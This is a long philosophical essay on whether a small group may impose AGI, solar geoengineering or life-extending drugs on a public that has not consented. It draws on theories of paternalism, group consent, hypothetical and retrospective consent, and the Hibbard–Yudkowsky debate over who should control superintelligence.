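The political philosopher Jonathan Quong objects to paternalism because of the judgement behind it, that someone can't be relied on to pursue her own interests. He argues that acting on this judgement fails to treat her as a free and equal citizen. He thinks this counts against a policy even when the policy is justified overall or leaves people's liberty untouched.

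On this view, two companies could release the same AI system and only one of them would be paternalistic. It would be the one that thinks the unconvinced don't know what is good for them, rather than the one that thinks their worries are sensible but must be overridden for the sake of dying patients. Steve Fuller, a theorist of transhumanism, comes close to the paternalistic attitude in BioEdge's *An uphill battle for transhumanists*. He complains that sceptics passively accept their future and always expect radical change to be bad, and remarks, "If you're a transhumanist, ordinary people are zombies." Fuller proposes only to educate them, which leaves them free to disagree. Quong's objection would apply in full to someone who shared his opinion of the public and had the power to do more than educate.

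Critics of Quong reply that it can't be wrong to act on a belief about someone's judgement if the evidence supports it. De Marneffe points out that errors in practical judgement are normal, so thinking someone is wrong about one decision doesn't imply that she is stupid. And people's moral equality doesn't depend on their being equally prudent. This is a good reply about moral status, but a policy can still lower people's social standing if it encourages others to look down on them. A seat belt law largely avoids this because it treats everyone, legislators included, as liable to the same mistake. A small movement that thinks it sees what the rest of humanity can't is much less likely to treat itself as liable to the mistakes it sees in others.

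Seana Shiffrin's account of paternalism is broader still. For her, it is enough that the paternalist thinks he knows better than other people about something that is theirs to decide, even if he isn't concerned with their welfare. This would cover a movement that cares more about humanity's future than about any particular sceptic.

Paternalism of this kind doesn't require force. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropists can be paternalistic even when their gifts are generous and do good, because they can use gifts to substitute their own judgement for the recipients'. A foundation might offer to pay for a poor district's schools if the district adopts the foundation's curriculum. The district can refuse, but only by giving up money it badly needs. The same complaint would apply to a donor who paid for geoengineering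 research in a poor country and alone chose what the scientists studied, or to an AI company that shared its profits only as services it had picked. Both could answer it by letting the recipients decide how to use the money.

### Ignorance and soft paternalism

Many people who reject a new technology know little about it, which might seem to give the group more latitude. John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and we can't warn him in time, we may hold him back. Under what Joel Feinberg called soft paternalism, we may do this only to find out whether he knows about the danger and is acting voluntarily. If he knows and still wants to cross, we have to let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

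Soft paternalism allows the group to make sure that people have the facts, but if they hear the evidence and still say no, the group has to accept their answer. Similarly, Mill's bystander stops a man from crossing an unsafe bridge only long enough to warn him. A group that built AGI on the grounds that the public was too ill-informed to want it would be forcing people to take a risk they had not chosen.

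Sometimes nobody knows whether a new technology is safe. If this ignorance made people's refusal involuntary, it would also make their acceptance involuntary, along with the group's own decision to proceed. A soft paternalist who reasoned this way would have to stop everyone from going ahead, including the group. It makes more sense to say that people can voluntarily accept or refuse an unknown danger as long as they know it is unknown.

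What Gerald Dworkin calls weak paternalism lets us interfere with people's mistakes about facts but not their mistakes about values. We could stop a man who jumps from a window because he thinks he will float, since jumping would defeat his own aims, but not one who jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. Similarly, someone who refuses a life-extending drug because she expects to spend the extra century in a nursing home is mistaken by her own standards if the drug really keeps people young. Someone who refuses it because she thinks a good life has a natural length has not made that mistake, even if the data show that the drug adds healthy years.

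Richard Arneson, who once opposed paternalism, argues in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg made the best available case against hard paternalism and that this case fails. Gerald Dworkin suggests that we might all agree to let the law make us wear seat belts, because we know that we care too little about the future. But a seat belt is a small imposition, researchers can study its effects in many crashes, and legislators can repeal the law. Even if Arneson is right, a group that wants to force an untested and irreversible change on people would have a much harder case to make than legislators who require seat belts.

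### Mill's argument and its limits

In an earlier essay also called *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill. The first is that interfering with people for their own good usually does more harm than good. This supports a presumption against paternalism but not an absolute ban, because an outsider will sometimes know better. The second is that choosing for oneself is valuable in itself. In Mill's view, a person's way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself.

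Sládeček (2024), in *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*, defends a modest version of the claim that people are the best judges of their own good. Others may know more than I do about my health, but if stamp collecting brings me peace and joy, they can hardly tell me it doesn't suit me. He limits the claim to fairly trivial activities that harm nobody. It also seems to cover the translator's love of her craft, though her craft matters far more to her life than a hobby would.

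Mill opposed paternalism but made an exception for voluntary slavery. He wouldn't let people sell themselves, because they would give up the freedom to make any later choice. His reasoning is also relevant to irreversible technologies. It suggests that even willing adults should not be allowed to hand their government over to an AGI permanently, because they would be using their freedom to end it.

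Mill's rule that each person should be left alone also applies only to conduct that mainly affects that person. Taking a pill to live longer is roughly that kind of conduct. Dimming the sun is not, because it would cool the planet for everyone. Neither the people who want a cooler planet nor those who want to leave the sky as it is can call the decision a private matter, since either choice would settle the question for everyone.

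### When some people want it and others don't

Towns faced the same difficulty when they began adding fluoride to drinking water to protect people's teeth. The whole town has to drink it, and a minority usually objects. In the 1980s Arneson, Feinberg and Gerald Dworkin all argued roughly that if the majority wants the policy for its own benefit, and officials adopt it for that reason, it isn't paternalistic, although it may be unfair to the rest. Grill calls this the "willing majority view".

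De Marneffe's test gives a more precise answer if we apply it to each dissenter. The policy isn't paternalistic toward anyone if the benefit to the majority's teeth is enough to justify it. But if officials also need to count the benefit to the dissenters' teeth, the policy is paternalistic toward them, however large the majority.

Grill thinks the willing majority view leaves out what happens to the minority. In an earlier article, *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, he objects that the view would let a health-conscious majority impose a strict regime on everyone without addressing the minority's liberty. He therefore asks when a group can count as having consented even though some members have not.

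Grill starts with the share of members who agree, but some may agree for the sake of the people who don't. Someone who never gambles might support a ban on gambling because she thinks it would be good for gamblers. Her agreement can't authorise the ban on their behalf, because she is just another paternalist, however many people share her view. Counting only people who want the ban for themselves has a strange result, though, because adding supporters can defeat the ban. Grill imagines a town of 24 in which 20 addicts want a ban to help them stop, two non-gamblers support it for others' sake and two keen gamblers oppose it. Suppose the ban needs 70% support. The addicts make up 83% of the town, so it passes. If five more well-meaning non-gamblers arrive, the addicts' share falls to 69% and the ban fails. If four more keen gamblers arrive instead, the share is 71% and the ban survives.

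Comparing the addicts only with the objectors avoids this. The addicts then have 20 votes out of 22, or 91%, and adding non-gamblers doesn't change that share. Adding four more gamblers lowers it to 77%. But if well-meaning supporters are left out entirely, the preferences of three other people could decide whether a town with a million such supporters had consented. Grill suggests that a more complex rule might count these supporters but give them less weight.

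This is awkward for a movement that wants to help humanity. Suppose that 1.5 million of the 2 million supporters in the example want the technology mainly for other people's sake. That leaves half a million who want it for themselves and 4.5 million who object, so support by this measure falls from 31% of people with a view to 10%. Some opponents would also be objecting for others' sake, and excluding them would raise the figure. But the movement can't count its wish to help people as their consent.

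Whether a group has consented also depends on how much its members have at stake. Grill describes a Spartan army in which 81% of the warriors mildly welcome a rule against lounging in the courtyard, while the other 19% need those afternoons to bear the training. In his Athens, 81% are desperate for a courtyard where they can talk, and the other 19% would only have a slightly longer walk. The percentages are the same, but it is much more plausible that the Athenians consented as a group.

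However, once a rule counts gains and losses, it can turn into ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the net effects on everyone, including benefits to people who refused them, regardless of who agreed to what. Grill leaves open how far to go toward such a rule. Someone who cares about consent should probably stop well short of it, because it would again count benefits that people don't want.

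### Being right and being boss

A group might give up any claim to know what is good for each person and still think its expertise entitles it to decide. In *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument that a small elite should rule because political questions have true answers, the elite knows them, and people who know the answers should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that an elite knows them better. Estlund instead rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. He adds in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that he need not doubt economists' wisdom himself, because it is enough that some reasonable citizens could.

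Bryan Caplan, his opponent in that debate, replied in Cato Unbound's *The Bossy Majority* (2006) that majorities boss people around as well, and that if it is arrogant to do this because you know better, it must be more arrogant when you don't. Estlund agreed that majorities are bosses, but denied that knowing best could make anyone a legitimate one. Caplan answered in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a more satisfactory reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's standard, which depends on what people with many different outlooks could accept, comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

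Thomas Mulligan raises the related objection that Estlund's arguments against rule by the knowledgeable would also defeat democracy and every other plausible system. Reasonable people can presumably object to something in each of them.

Jason Brennan avoids the fallacy. In an article that Caplan praises in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not have the vote. His argument requires only that incompetence is a reason to deny someone power over others, not that experts have a right to rule. Likewise, a defendant can object to a jury that slept through the evidence without thinking that smarter jurors have a right to try him.

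These are serious arguments against majority rule, but none of them justifies putting a small group in charge. If Brennan is right, whoever decides about AGI must be competent, and a company would have to prove its competence to outsiders. If Mulligan is right, Estlund's standard is too strict for any government to meet, but it doesn't follow that a company meets a better standard.

Caplan says that a panel of economists that stops the majority from imposing a tariff isn't so much bossing the majority as stopping it from bossing consumers. A group that kept a majority from banning a drug could make the same claim, but a group that cooled the planet could not, because it would be imposing its own decision on other people.

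### Hibbard and Yudkowsky

In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about who should control superintelligence. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) accused Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute, of neglecting politics. The institute expected any rules from Congress to be unworkable, and thought the most advanced projects would attract the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to make AI safe. Hibbard replied that companies and governments would own the most powerful machines and would build them to pursue profit or military power, unless a public movement forced them to protect everyone.

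Yudkowsky (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, answered, "There is nothing to fight over." He thought people would destroy the world by accident, not on purpose. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI any values at all would also know how to give it values that fairly represented the species, so people fighting over whose values it should have were fighting over who would get to commit suicide. He thought voting would make sense if officials could understand the choices and if the developers' conflict of interest with the public mattered more than their greater skill. He didn't believe this was true of an AI that could rapidly improve itself, but said that if it were, he might treat the matter as ordinary politics.

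Hibbard thought officials could regulate an AI without being able to build one. Hibbard compared them to the government workers who oversee nuclear power, and noted that Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building new nuclear plants because they doubted the plants' safety.

Yudkowsky then challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific rule that would help. Hibbard proposed that any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, must start with human happiness as its only value. It would learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language. Either the government would run the only project, or inspectors would join the design teams of licensed projects. Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this rule by filling the world with tiny mannequins. Hibbard thought a truly intelligent machine would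 understand that happiness involves family, freedom and meaningful work.

In the same exchange, Yudkowsky wrote, "There is no divine right of democracy; it does not confer infallibility." He thought Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard replied that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the institute.

Yudkowsky seems to have had the stronger technical argument. A machine could understand what happiness involves and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded, and a law that fixed the wrong goal for every powerful AI could be catastrophic. But this shows only that Hibbard's rule was bad. Supporters of democracy don't have to think that voters are infallible, and Estlund doesn't. Even if only exceptionally skilled people can build a safe AI, someone still has to judge who they are, and everyone would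 suffer if that judgement were wrong. Promising to represent the whole species doesn't solve this problem, because the builders would decide what counted as representing it.

Hibbard also argued on moral grounds that people who respect humanity enough to want a safe singularity for it should respect it enough to seek its consent. This is close to Quong's complaint about paternalism. His argument is hard to reconcile with a hope he had expressed three days earlier. He expected an AI devoted to human happiness to learn that tolerant people are happier than intolerant ones, and therefore to promote tolerance. Most of the good reasons to discourage intolerance concern its victims, but a machine that changed people's values to make them happier would be paternalistic toward them, even if voters had approved the machine.

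Two years later, Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) added that a small group couldn't escape politics anyway. Hibbard predicted that if the institute succeeded, the American government would take over its project and threaten to imprison staff who continued. He said the government had done this in 1977 to George Davida, a professor who had applied to patent an encryption device.

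### When the opponents are paternalistic

If a majority banned a life-extending drug because it thought people would be bored by age 200, the ban would meet Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism, since it would restrict willing adults, without their consent, for their own good. The law might punish only sellers, but Mill argued that such a ban is objectionable because it violates buyers' freedom. Dworkin calls such cases "impure" paternalism because the law restricts more people than it is meant to protect.

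Other reasons for the same ban would not be paternalistic. A majority might worry about paying pensions for 135 years, which is a cost to other people. It might also think that living so long is wrong. Philosophers call a ban on that ground legal moralism, and Ronald Dworkin's right to moral independence would count against it. A soft paternalist would not object if a government held the drug back until buyers could learn its effects. Once good information was available, a ban to protect buyers from their own choice would be hard paternalism.

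Most calls to prohibit superintelligence rest on the danger to everyone, so they aren't paternalistic toward an engineer who would happily take the risk himself. Nor is a translator being paternalistic if she opposes AI to keep her own job. But some people also oppose advanced AI because they think a world without work would leave others idle and unhappy. If they used this as a reason to keep AI from people who would love to stop working, they would be deciding what was good for those people.

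Supporters can therefore fairly hold opponents to the same test that supporters face. A ban isn't paternalistic if it would be justified even without counting its benefits to the people who want the technology. A ban on superintelligence could pass this test if the danger to others is anywhere near as great as many researchers think, but a ban on a safe drug that affected only its users could not.

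### Opting out

A group selling a life-extending drug can easily answer the charge of paternalism by letting people decline it. Someone who believes God sets the length of a life can refuse the drug, and nobody has interfered with her body or her choices.

Declining has to be a real option, though. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for gently steering people's choices, require that a "nudge" forbid nothing and not significantly change anyone's economic incentives. A pension scheme that enrols employees automatically but lets them leave easily meets this standard. The standard is useful here too, because if insurers tripled their prices for people who aged normally, the believer could still refuse the drug, but many people in her position could no longer afford to. Employees may be glad of a pension they did nothing to get, but it would also be wrong to copy automatic enrolment for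 the drug, because people who have never heard of it haven't agreed to live to 200.

People can opt out of AGI only in part. Someone can refuse to use a chatbot, and a government could guarantee her the right to see a human doctor or speak to a human official. This would cost money, because someone would have to keep training human doctors after most patients had stopped seeing them, and an AI company that took refusal seriously could help pay. But the guarantee would not protect her from a change in who holds power or from a machine that killed everyone.

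No one could opt out of the cooling from solar geoengineering, so a group considering it should first check whether it can offer something people can refuse. A town that wants to improve its residents' teeth can hand out fluoride pills, although the philosopher J.D. Trout assumes that treating the water is cheaper and more effective. The equivalents for a hotter world include sea walls, air conditioning and drought-resistant crops. They wouldn't replace solar geoengineering, but they would help people who want protection without imposing anything on those who don't.

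If these measures aren't enough and a group still wants to cool the planet for the villages' sake, it should tell the farmer that this is its reason and offer to compensate her for her losses. She might accept the reason as honest even if she thought it insufficient. But if she had studied the forecasts and said no, and the group then told her the programme was for her own good, she could reasonably take offence.

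## Approval people would give later or if better informed

The farmer has studied the forecasts and said no, but the group may doubt that this is what she really wants. Its members could say that she would agree if she understood the climate models properly, or that she will thank them after a few cooler summers. Movements find both claims appealing because either one lets them treat a refusal as delayed approval.

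### Agreement nobody gave

Hypothetical consent, the third kind that Wong considers, is agreement a person has not given but would give under stated conditions. The easiest examples are medical. A doctor may give blood to a patient who arrives unconscious and bleeding, because the patient would surely accept it if awake.

Rawls built a theory of justice around an agreement of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes his "original position" as an imaginary agreement among representatives of everyone in a society about its basic terms of cooperation. The parties don't know their own talents or convictions, so they can't bargain for rules that favour themselves, and Rawls thought they would choose his principles.

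Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, asked why a hypothetical agreement should matter to real people, who never made it. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, "is no contract at all". Suppose you and I are playing poker and discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. You want to throw in the hand, but I refuse because I am about to win. You might say that I would have agreed to your rule if someone had raised the matter before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only a way of saying that the rule is obviously fair. If I can rebut that argument, my hypothetical agreement gives me no further reason to accept the rule, since I never actually agreed to it.

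He also imagines an owner who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because she didn't know its value. On Tuesday she learns that it is worth far more. A buyer can't make her sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because she would have accepted that price on Monday.

A movement that appeals to what people would say if they knew more still needs their actual consent, even though its case differs from that of the painting's owner, who would have agreed only because he knew less. Suppose I refuse your $100 because I think the painting is valuable, and you know that it is a fake. I would gladly sell if I knew that too. You may tell me, but you still need my agreement before you take the painting and leave the money.

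### Reasons without permission

The movement could concede that hypothetical consent gives it no permission but still argue that such consent shows the project is good. This is often true. If every well-informed person would agree to a cooling programme, it is probably because the programme would save lives and crops, which are good reasons for it. But the movement could then give those reasons directly. Enoch (2017) sets out this objection formally in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. If an act is permissible because people would agree to it, and they would agree for certain reasons, then those reasons make the act permissible and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing.

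Enoch thinks the objection goes slightly too far. He compares the unconscious patient with an unconscious Christian Scientist whose religion leads her to reject transfusions. Survival might be equally good for both, yet giving blood to the Christian Scientist seems more troubling. What she would have said matters even if her reasons are bad, because it reflects commitments central to her life.

Enoch calls this concern non-alienation and distinguishes it from sovereignty, which is having the last word on a matter that is yours to decide. He gives the example of his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. His deep commitments don't depend on salt, but it is his dinner, and telling him that he would choose differently under other conditions wouldn't justify her refusal. In his view, hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern about alienation,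 but never the concern about sovereignty.

Enoch thinks sovereignty matters a great deal in politics. Someone who ruled in line with everybody's deepest commitments, but gave them no say, would still be a dictator. He therefore considers it hopeless to base political authority on hypothetical consent. Similarly, if a company's AGI suited everyone's values, that would count in the company's favour but would not give it the right to decide. The company also has less excuse than a doctor who has to guess what her unconscious patient would say, because it can ask the public.

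Even people who would certainly agree may mind not being asked. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would happily lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking.

### What a fully informed person would want

"They would agree if they understood" can also be a claim about what is good for people. Some philosophers think a person's good is, roughly, whatever she would choose for herself if she knew all the facts and could vividly imagine every life open to her. Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed well-known versions of this full-information account. Critics often call the informed self an "Ideal Advisor".

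The idea is attractive because knowing more often improves what we want. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995), a thirsty man stops wanting to drink from a glass when he learns it contains poison. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing they are incompatible.

But David Sobel had already argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable. The advisor has to know what each life is like for the person living it. In *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern reconstructs Sobel's argument and describes two ways the advisor might find out. She could live the lives one after another and remember them all, but after a lifetime with AGI she could not experience a translator's life as it feels to someone who has never known anything else. Or she could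 forget each life before starting the next and recover all her memories at the end, but she would then have a separate verdict from inside each life, and these might conflict.

Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices, such as between a religious and a secular life, where people come to value different things depending on what they choose. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, discusses her worry that an advisor able to appreciate every life would have no personality from which to prefer one. Rosati also doubts that such an advisor has any authority over us, because full information accounts start from a person's present motives, which may conflict with that person's ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are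 part of their motives, so the account can include them.

Gwern answers Sobel by dropping the requirement that the advisor be infallible, since no method of moral judgement could meet it. An advisor might also rank many lives correctly and leave others unranked. This seems right, because nobody needs to sample every possible life to know that she shouldn't drink poison. But the answer helps a movement only with questions like that one. If the farmer has misread a rainfall chart, the group can say with some confidence what she would think after reading it properly. A company that says the translator would prefer a world without translators is guessing, because the translator would have to become a different person to hold that opinion.

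### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied a similar idea to all of humanity. It proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want under better conditions and act on that. In the simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is to have box B.

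Yudkowsky's proposed AI would model people's minds and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He includes growing up together because people change their minds partly by arguing with each other. Because the AI would also consider who people wish they were, it would disregard Fred's wish to kill Steve out of hatred if Fred hopes to become someone who hates nobody.

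People's wishes would often diverge even after all this, and the AI would act only where they agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might not agree about pizza toppings. In the 2004 version, agreement depends on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could cancel a weak, muddled one of 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop safely rather than guess.

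He had doubts about these rules before he published them. If changing the system required too much agreement, humanity might be stuck with the programmers' mistakes, so he came to see the rules as something people might choose later.

Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to keep programmers from imposing their own values. Programmers, he wrote, "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". Other people wanted to give an AI a short list of moral principles, and he asked what would happen if the list was wrong. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence and wondered what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew doing the same. They couldn't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They would need advice that he could accept and that they would follow themselves. If both sides followed such advice, neither could write its own morality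 into the machine.

### Who authorises the programmers

Yudkowsky makes a far more serious attempt to include everyone here than in *The Singularitarian Principles*. But someone still has to decide what counts as knowing more, how far to extrapolate and when to switch the machine on, and Yudkowsky admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision.

He therefore limits what the programmers may do. They must not steer the extrapolation once it is running, but they may shut it down at any time until the last moment, perhaps by a vote of the team. They might also appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. If the result is unacceptable, they may try another definition, but he would allow only about three attempts. Choosing among three options gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future.

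These are real constraints, but nobody outside the project appoints the team or the judge. The programmers can't make up for this by saying that humanity would approve if it understood, because that argument relies on the method they need to justify using. Yudkowsky's partial answer is that the machine would shut itself down if it found that people's extrapolated wishes were against it. By then, though, a small group would already have built a superintelligence, and it would use the group's definition of a wish to decide whether anyone objected.

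One of Yudkowsky's correspondents worried that an extrapolated majority might coerce everyone else. Yudkowsky agreed that it might, and even that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the machine. He said that either humanity or the programmers had the power to decide, and he thought that writing in such a bill would amount to taking over the world.

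People as they are now could instead decide, through actual institutions, whether to run such a machine and which rights to protect. Yudkowsky had little faith in those institutions, as his exchange with Hibbard the year before had shown. They might well decide badly, but their decision could authorise the project in a way that a prediction of people's wishes can't.

A movement without a superintelligence can't appeal to extrapolated volition, because Yudkowsky thinks people are too unreliable at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of interfering for other people's good. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it". He would not believe a politician who claimed to be following that person's volition while the person protested.

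### "They will thank us afterwards"

The law sometimes recognises retrospective consent, which is approval that people give after the act. If an agent sells your house without authority, you can approve the sale later, and the sale will then bind you as if you had authorised it beforehand. You can also refuse, so the agent takes a risk. People don't have that option with an irreversible technology once it has arrived.

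A group that expects people to be grateful later is acting before they are. Ronald Dworkin considers a patient who receives a transfusion while unconscious, later undergoes a religious conversion and condemns the doctor. The doctor can still defend herself by saying that the patient would have agreed at the time. If his later disapproval doesn't make the transfusion wrong, it is hard to see why people's later approval should make it right to do something they were refusing when it was done.

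Predicted gratitude might still be a good reason to think a choice is wise, but it can also support choices that seem unwise. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Elizabeth Harman (2009) describes deciding to work on a paper instead of going to a film because she knew she would be glad the next day, which looks like excellent reasoning. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, since she would love the child and be glad she had it, but Harman thinks she should wait.

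Harman accepts that the young mother can reasonably be glad her child exists, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. She reasonably prefers having had the child because she loves the child. At fourteen she doesn't yet love anyone who would be lost by waiting, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer having a child now. Harman concludes that we shouldn't always prefer now what we will reasonably prefer later, even if we will know just as much then.

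The girl would probably be glad whatever she did. If she waited until her twenties and had a son named Tommy, she would love him and be glad she had waited. Asking which choice would make her more glad doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely cope and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. She would be passionately glad if she had the child, but only mildly relieved if she didn't.

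Later gladness is good evidence that a choice was good when whatever makes us glad also makes the choice good, as with the finished paper. Harman notes that this evidence can be undermined if the gladness is unreasonable, is based on misleading evidence, or comes from love for someone or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Almost everyone's opinion of a transformative technology would depend partly on their attachment to their own life and the people they love. The technology would change where people work and whom they meet, and therefore who is born. After a few generations, hardly anyone alive would have existed without it, and they could reasonably be glad of it for that reason alone. If people had rejected the technology, the different people born as a result could be glad of that for the same reason. Few of us would be here without the steam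 engine, and we can be glad of it, but we can't infer from this whether it was fair to the children who worked in the mills.

### When the experience changes the judge

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. She asks readers to imagine being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say they love it and that you would too, but their preferences have already changed. You find drinking blood disgusting now but would enjoy it afterwards. It is unclear which preference should decide the matter, and you can't find out in advance what being a vampire is like. Paul thinks having a child is a similar choice.

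She suggests that people can still rationally choose such an experience if they want to discover who they would become. That may be a good reason when they are deciding about their own lives, but a group that transformed a whole society out of the same curiosity would be taking risks with other people's lives.

Societies also lack a check that individuals have. If one person becomes a vampire, her family can tell her that she has changed for the worse. If a technology changes everybody within a generation, nobody will be left to judge it by the old standards, though books may preserve them. Paul's point also counts against confident opponents, who can't know what living with the technology would be like either, but they aren't asking anyone to accept a permanent change based on a forecast.

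People may also come to like something because they can't escape it, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) discusses such preferences, and starts from the observation that consent is extremely important yet often suspicious. If nobody could undo AGI, it would be sensible for people to accept it, and a survey taken thirty years later might mostly measure how well they had adapted.

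### Vaccination, conversion and critics who die out

A small child cries when a doctor vaccinates her against polio, but at thirty she is glad the doctor did it. Her gratitude is good evidence that the doctor was right, because the vaccine didn't give her the values she judges it by. She can also compare herself with people who weren't vaccinated. As Harman would expect, some people paralysed by polio value the lives they have made, but they can still want their own children vaccinated.

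Parents have the right to decide whether to vaccinate a small child because she can't decide for herself, not because she will be grateful later. If a doctor secretly vaccinated an adult who had refused, and she later changed her mind, he would still have wronged her, even though he was right about her health. A government that requires vaccination during an epidemic has a better justification, because the requirement protects other people.

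Suppose an army conquers a town, forces everyone to convert and teaches the new faith in every school. Fifty years later the townspeople are sincerely grateful and pity their unconverted grandparents. If a rival army had arrived first with a different religion, they would be equally grateful for that one. Their gratitude is therefore almost no evidence of which religion is true, or of whether either conquest did them any good. Either army would say that its converts can now see what their grandparents couldn't.

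A technology whose critics die out is harder to judge, because approval can rise without anyone being forced to believe anything. In the earlier example, 20% of a country approved of a project, 45% disapproved and 35% had no view. If everyone born later grows up with the technology and likes it, approval will be close to 100% after eighty or ninety years, even if nobody in the original population ever changes their mind.

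Sometimes the critics who die out were wrong. Yudkowsky points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000. The end of slavery would have horrified many of them, and interracial marriage would have horrified even most abolitionists. He asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and in these cases it clearly shouldn't have. But we have better reasons to approve of abolition than the death of its opponents, since enslaved people wanted their freedom in 1800 and the arguments for it were already good. A group waiting for its critics to die should be able to point to something similar, such as strong support now from the people its project would affect most.

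### Evidence that would make the prediction credible

Later approval is evidence for a project only if people would have been less likely to approve if the project had been a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 95% chance that most people end up grateful for a vaccine if it is good, and a 20% chance if it is harmful. Their gratitude then multiplies the odds that the vaccine was good by 95/20, or 4.75. If a conquered town had a 95% chance of being grateful for its conversion whether the conversion helped or hurt it, its gratitude would not change the odds that the conversion helped.

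Volunteers can provide useful evidence before a group imposes a technology on others. A company with a life-extending drug could give it to people who want it, ask them about it every year, and count those who quit as well as those who stay. Enthusiasts will probably like the drug more than other people would, so the company should try to recruit some doubters and interview similar people who declined. If the people who declined are as content as the volunteers, the volunteers' contentment is weak evidence for the drug. Even a good trial would take more than a century to show what life is like at age 200.

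This method is much less useful for solar geoengineering or AGI. Solar geoengineering would cool the whole planet, so no village could try it alone. People can try particular AI systems at work or in hospitals, and their opinions are useful, but they would be judging those systems in a world that still ran mostly on human labour.

Approval also means more when people can go back. If most volunteers could stop taking the drug without harm but choose to continue, they are probably not just resigned to it. However, stopping has to be a practical option. A country might be able to stop releasing particles at any time, but if the greenhouse gases were still there, temperatures would rise again quickly. People might then vote to continue more because they feared stopping than because they were satisfied with the programme.

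Finally, people must be free to criticise the technology and to hear from others who do. A group that funds the research, owns the main sources of news or can punish complaints should not put much weight on the praise it receives. AI companies have an unusual problem because people increasingly ask chatbots for information and advice. People who learned about AGI mainly from an AGI might approve of it for good reasons, but the company that trained the system would be badly placed to make that claim.

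A group with all this evidence would have less need to predict anyone's gratitude. It could show the farmer what the volunteers said, including those who were at first as sceptical as she was, and ask her again.

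## Acting without approval in an emergency or a race

A group may say it has no time to ask the farmer again, because its country is about to flood or a careless rival is about to build the same technology. Ordinary morality lets people skip permission in an emergency. A hiker caught in a blizzard, for example, may break into a stranger's cabin without first finding the owner. A group that wants to skip permission for something that affects the whole planet has to show that its case is like hers.

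### An island that cools the planet

In *Who May Geoengineer* (2021), the philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith imagines Oceania, a moderately wealthy island state that rising seas are about to destroy. Sea walls would cost too much or take too long, and international climate policy is moving too slowly to help. Oceania designs a reflective particle, releases it into the upper atmosphere and survives.

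Self-defence justifies this less clearly than it would justify a war against a neighbour who opened a dam and flooded the island. Smith points out that people may defend themselves only against unjustified threats, and part of this threat is justified, because a growing share of emissions comes from people escaping severe poverty. Unlike an army, which can aim at the aggressor, Oceania can't aim its particles at anyone. Smith expects them to disrupt rainfall mostly in Africa and Asia, so the island would save itself by harming people whose emissions are the easiest to justify.

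Smith also thinks this harm is more than a side effect, because cooling the planet redirects the danger of climate change from the islanders onto other innocent people. He compares it to leaving a note that tricks a gangster who is trying to kill you into attacking your neighbour. That would be wrong, even though perhaps you may shoot at the gangster when you could hit a bystander.

Necessity, the hiker's excuse for damaging a door to save a life, doesn't fit Oceania's case either, because the cooling programme would endanger some lives to save others. Killing one conjoined twin to save the other may be excusable if both would otherwise die, but some of the programme's victims would have lived if Oceania had done nothing.

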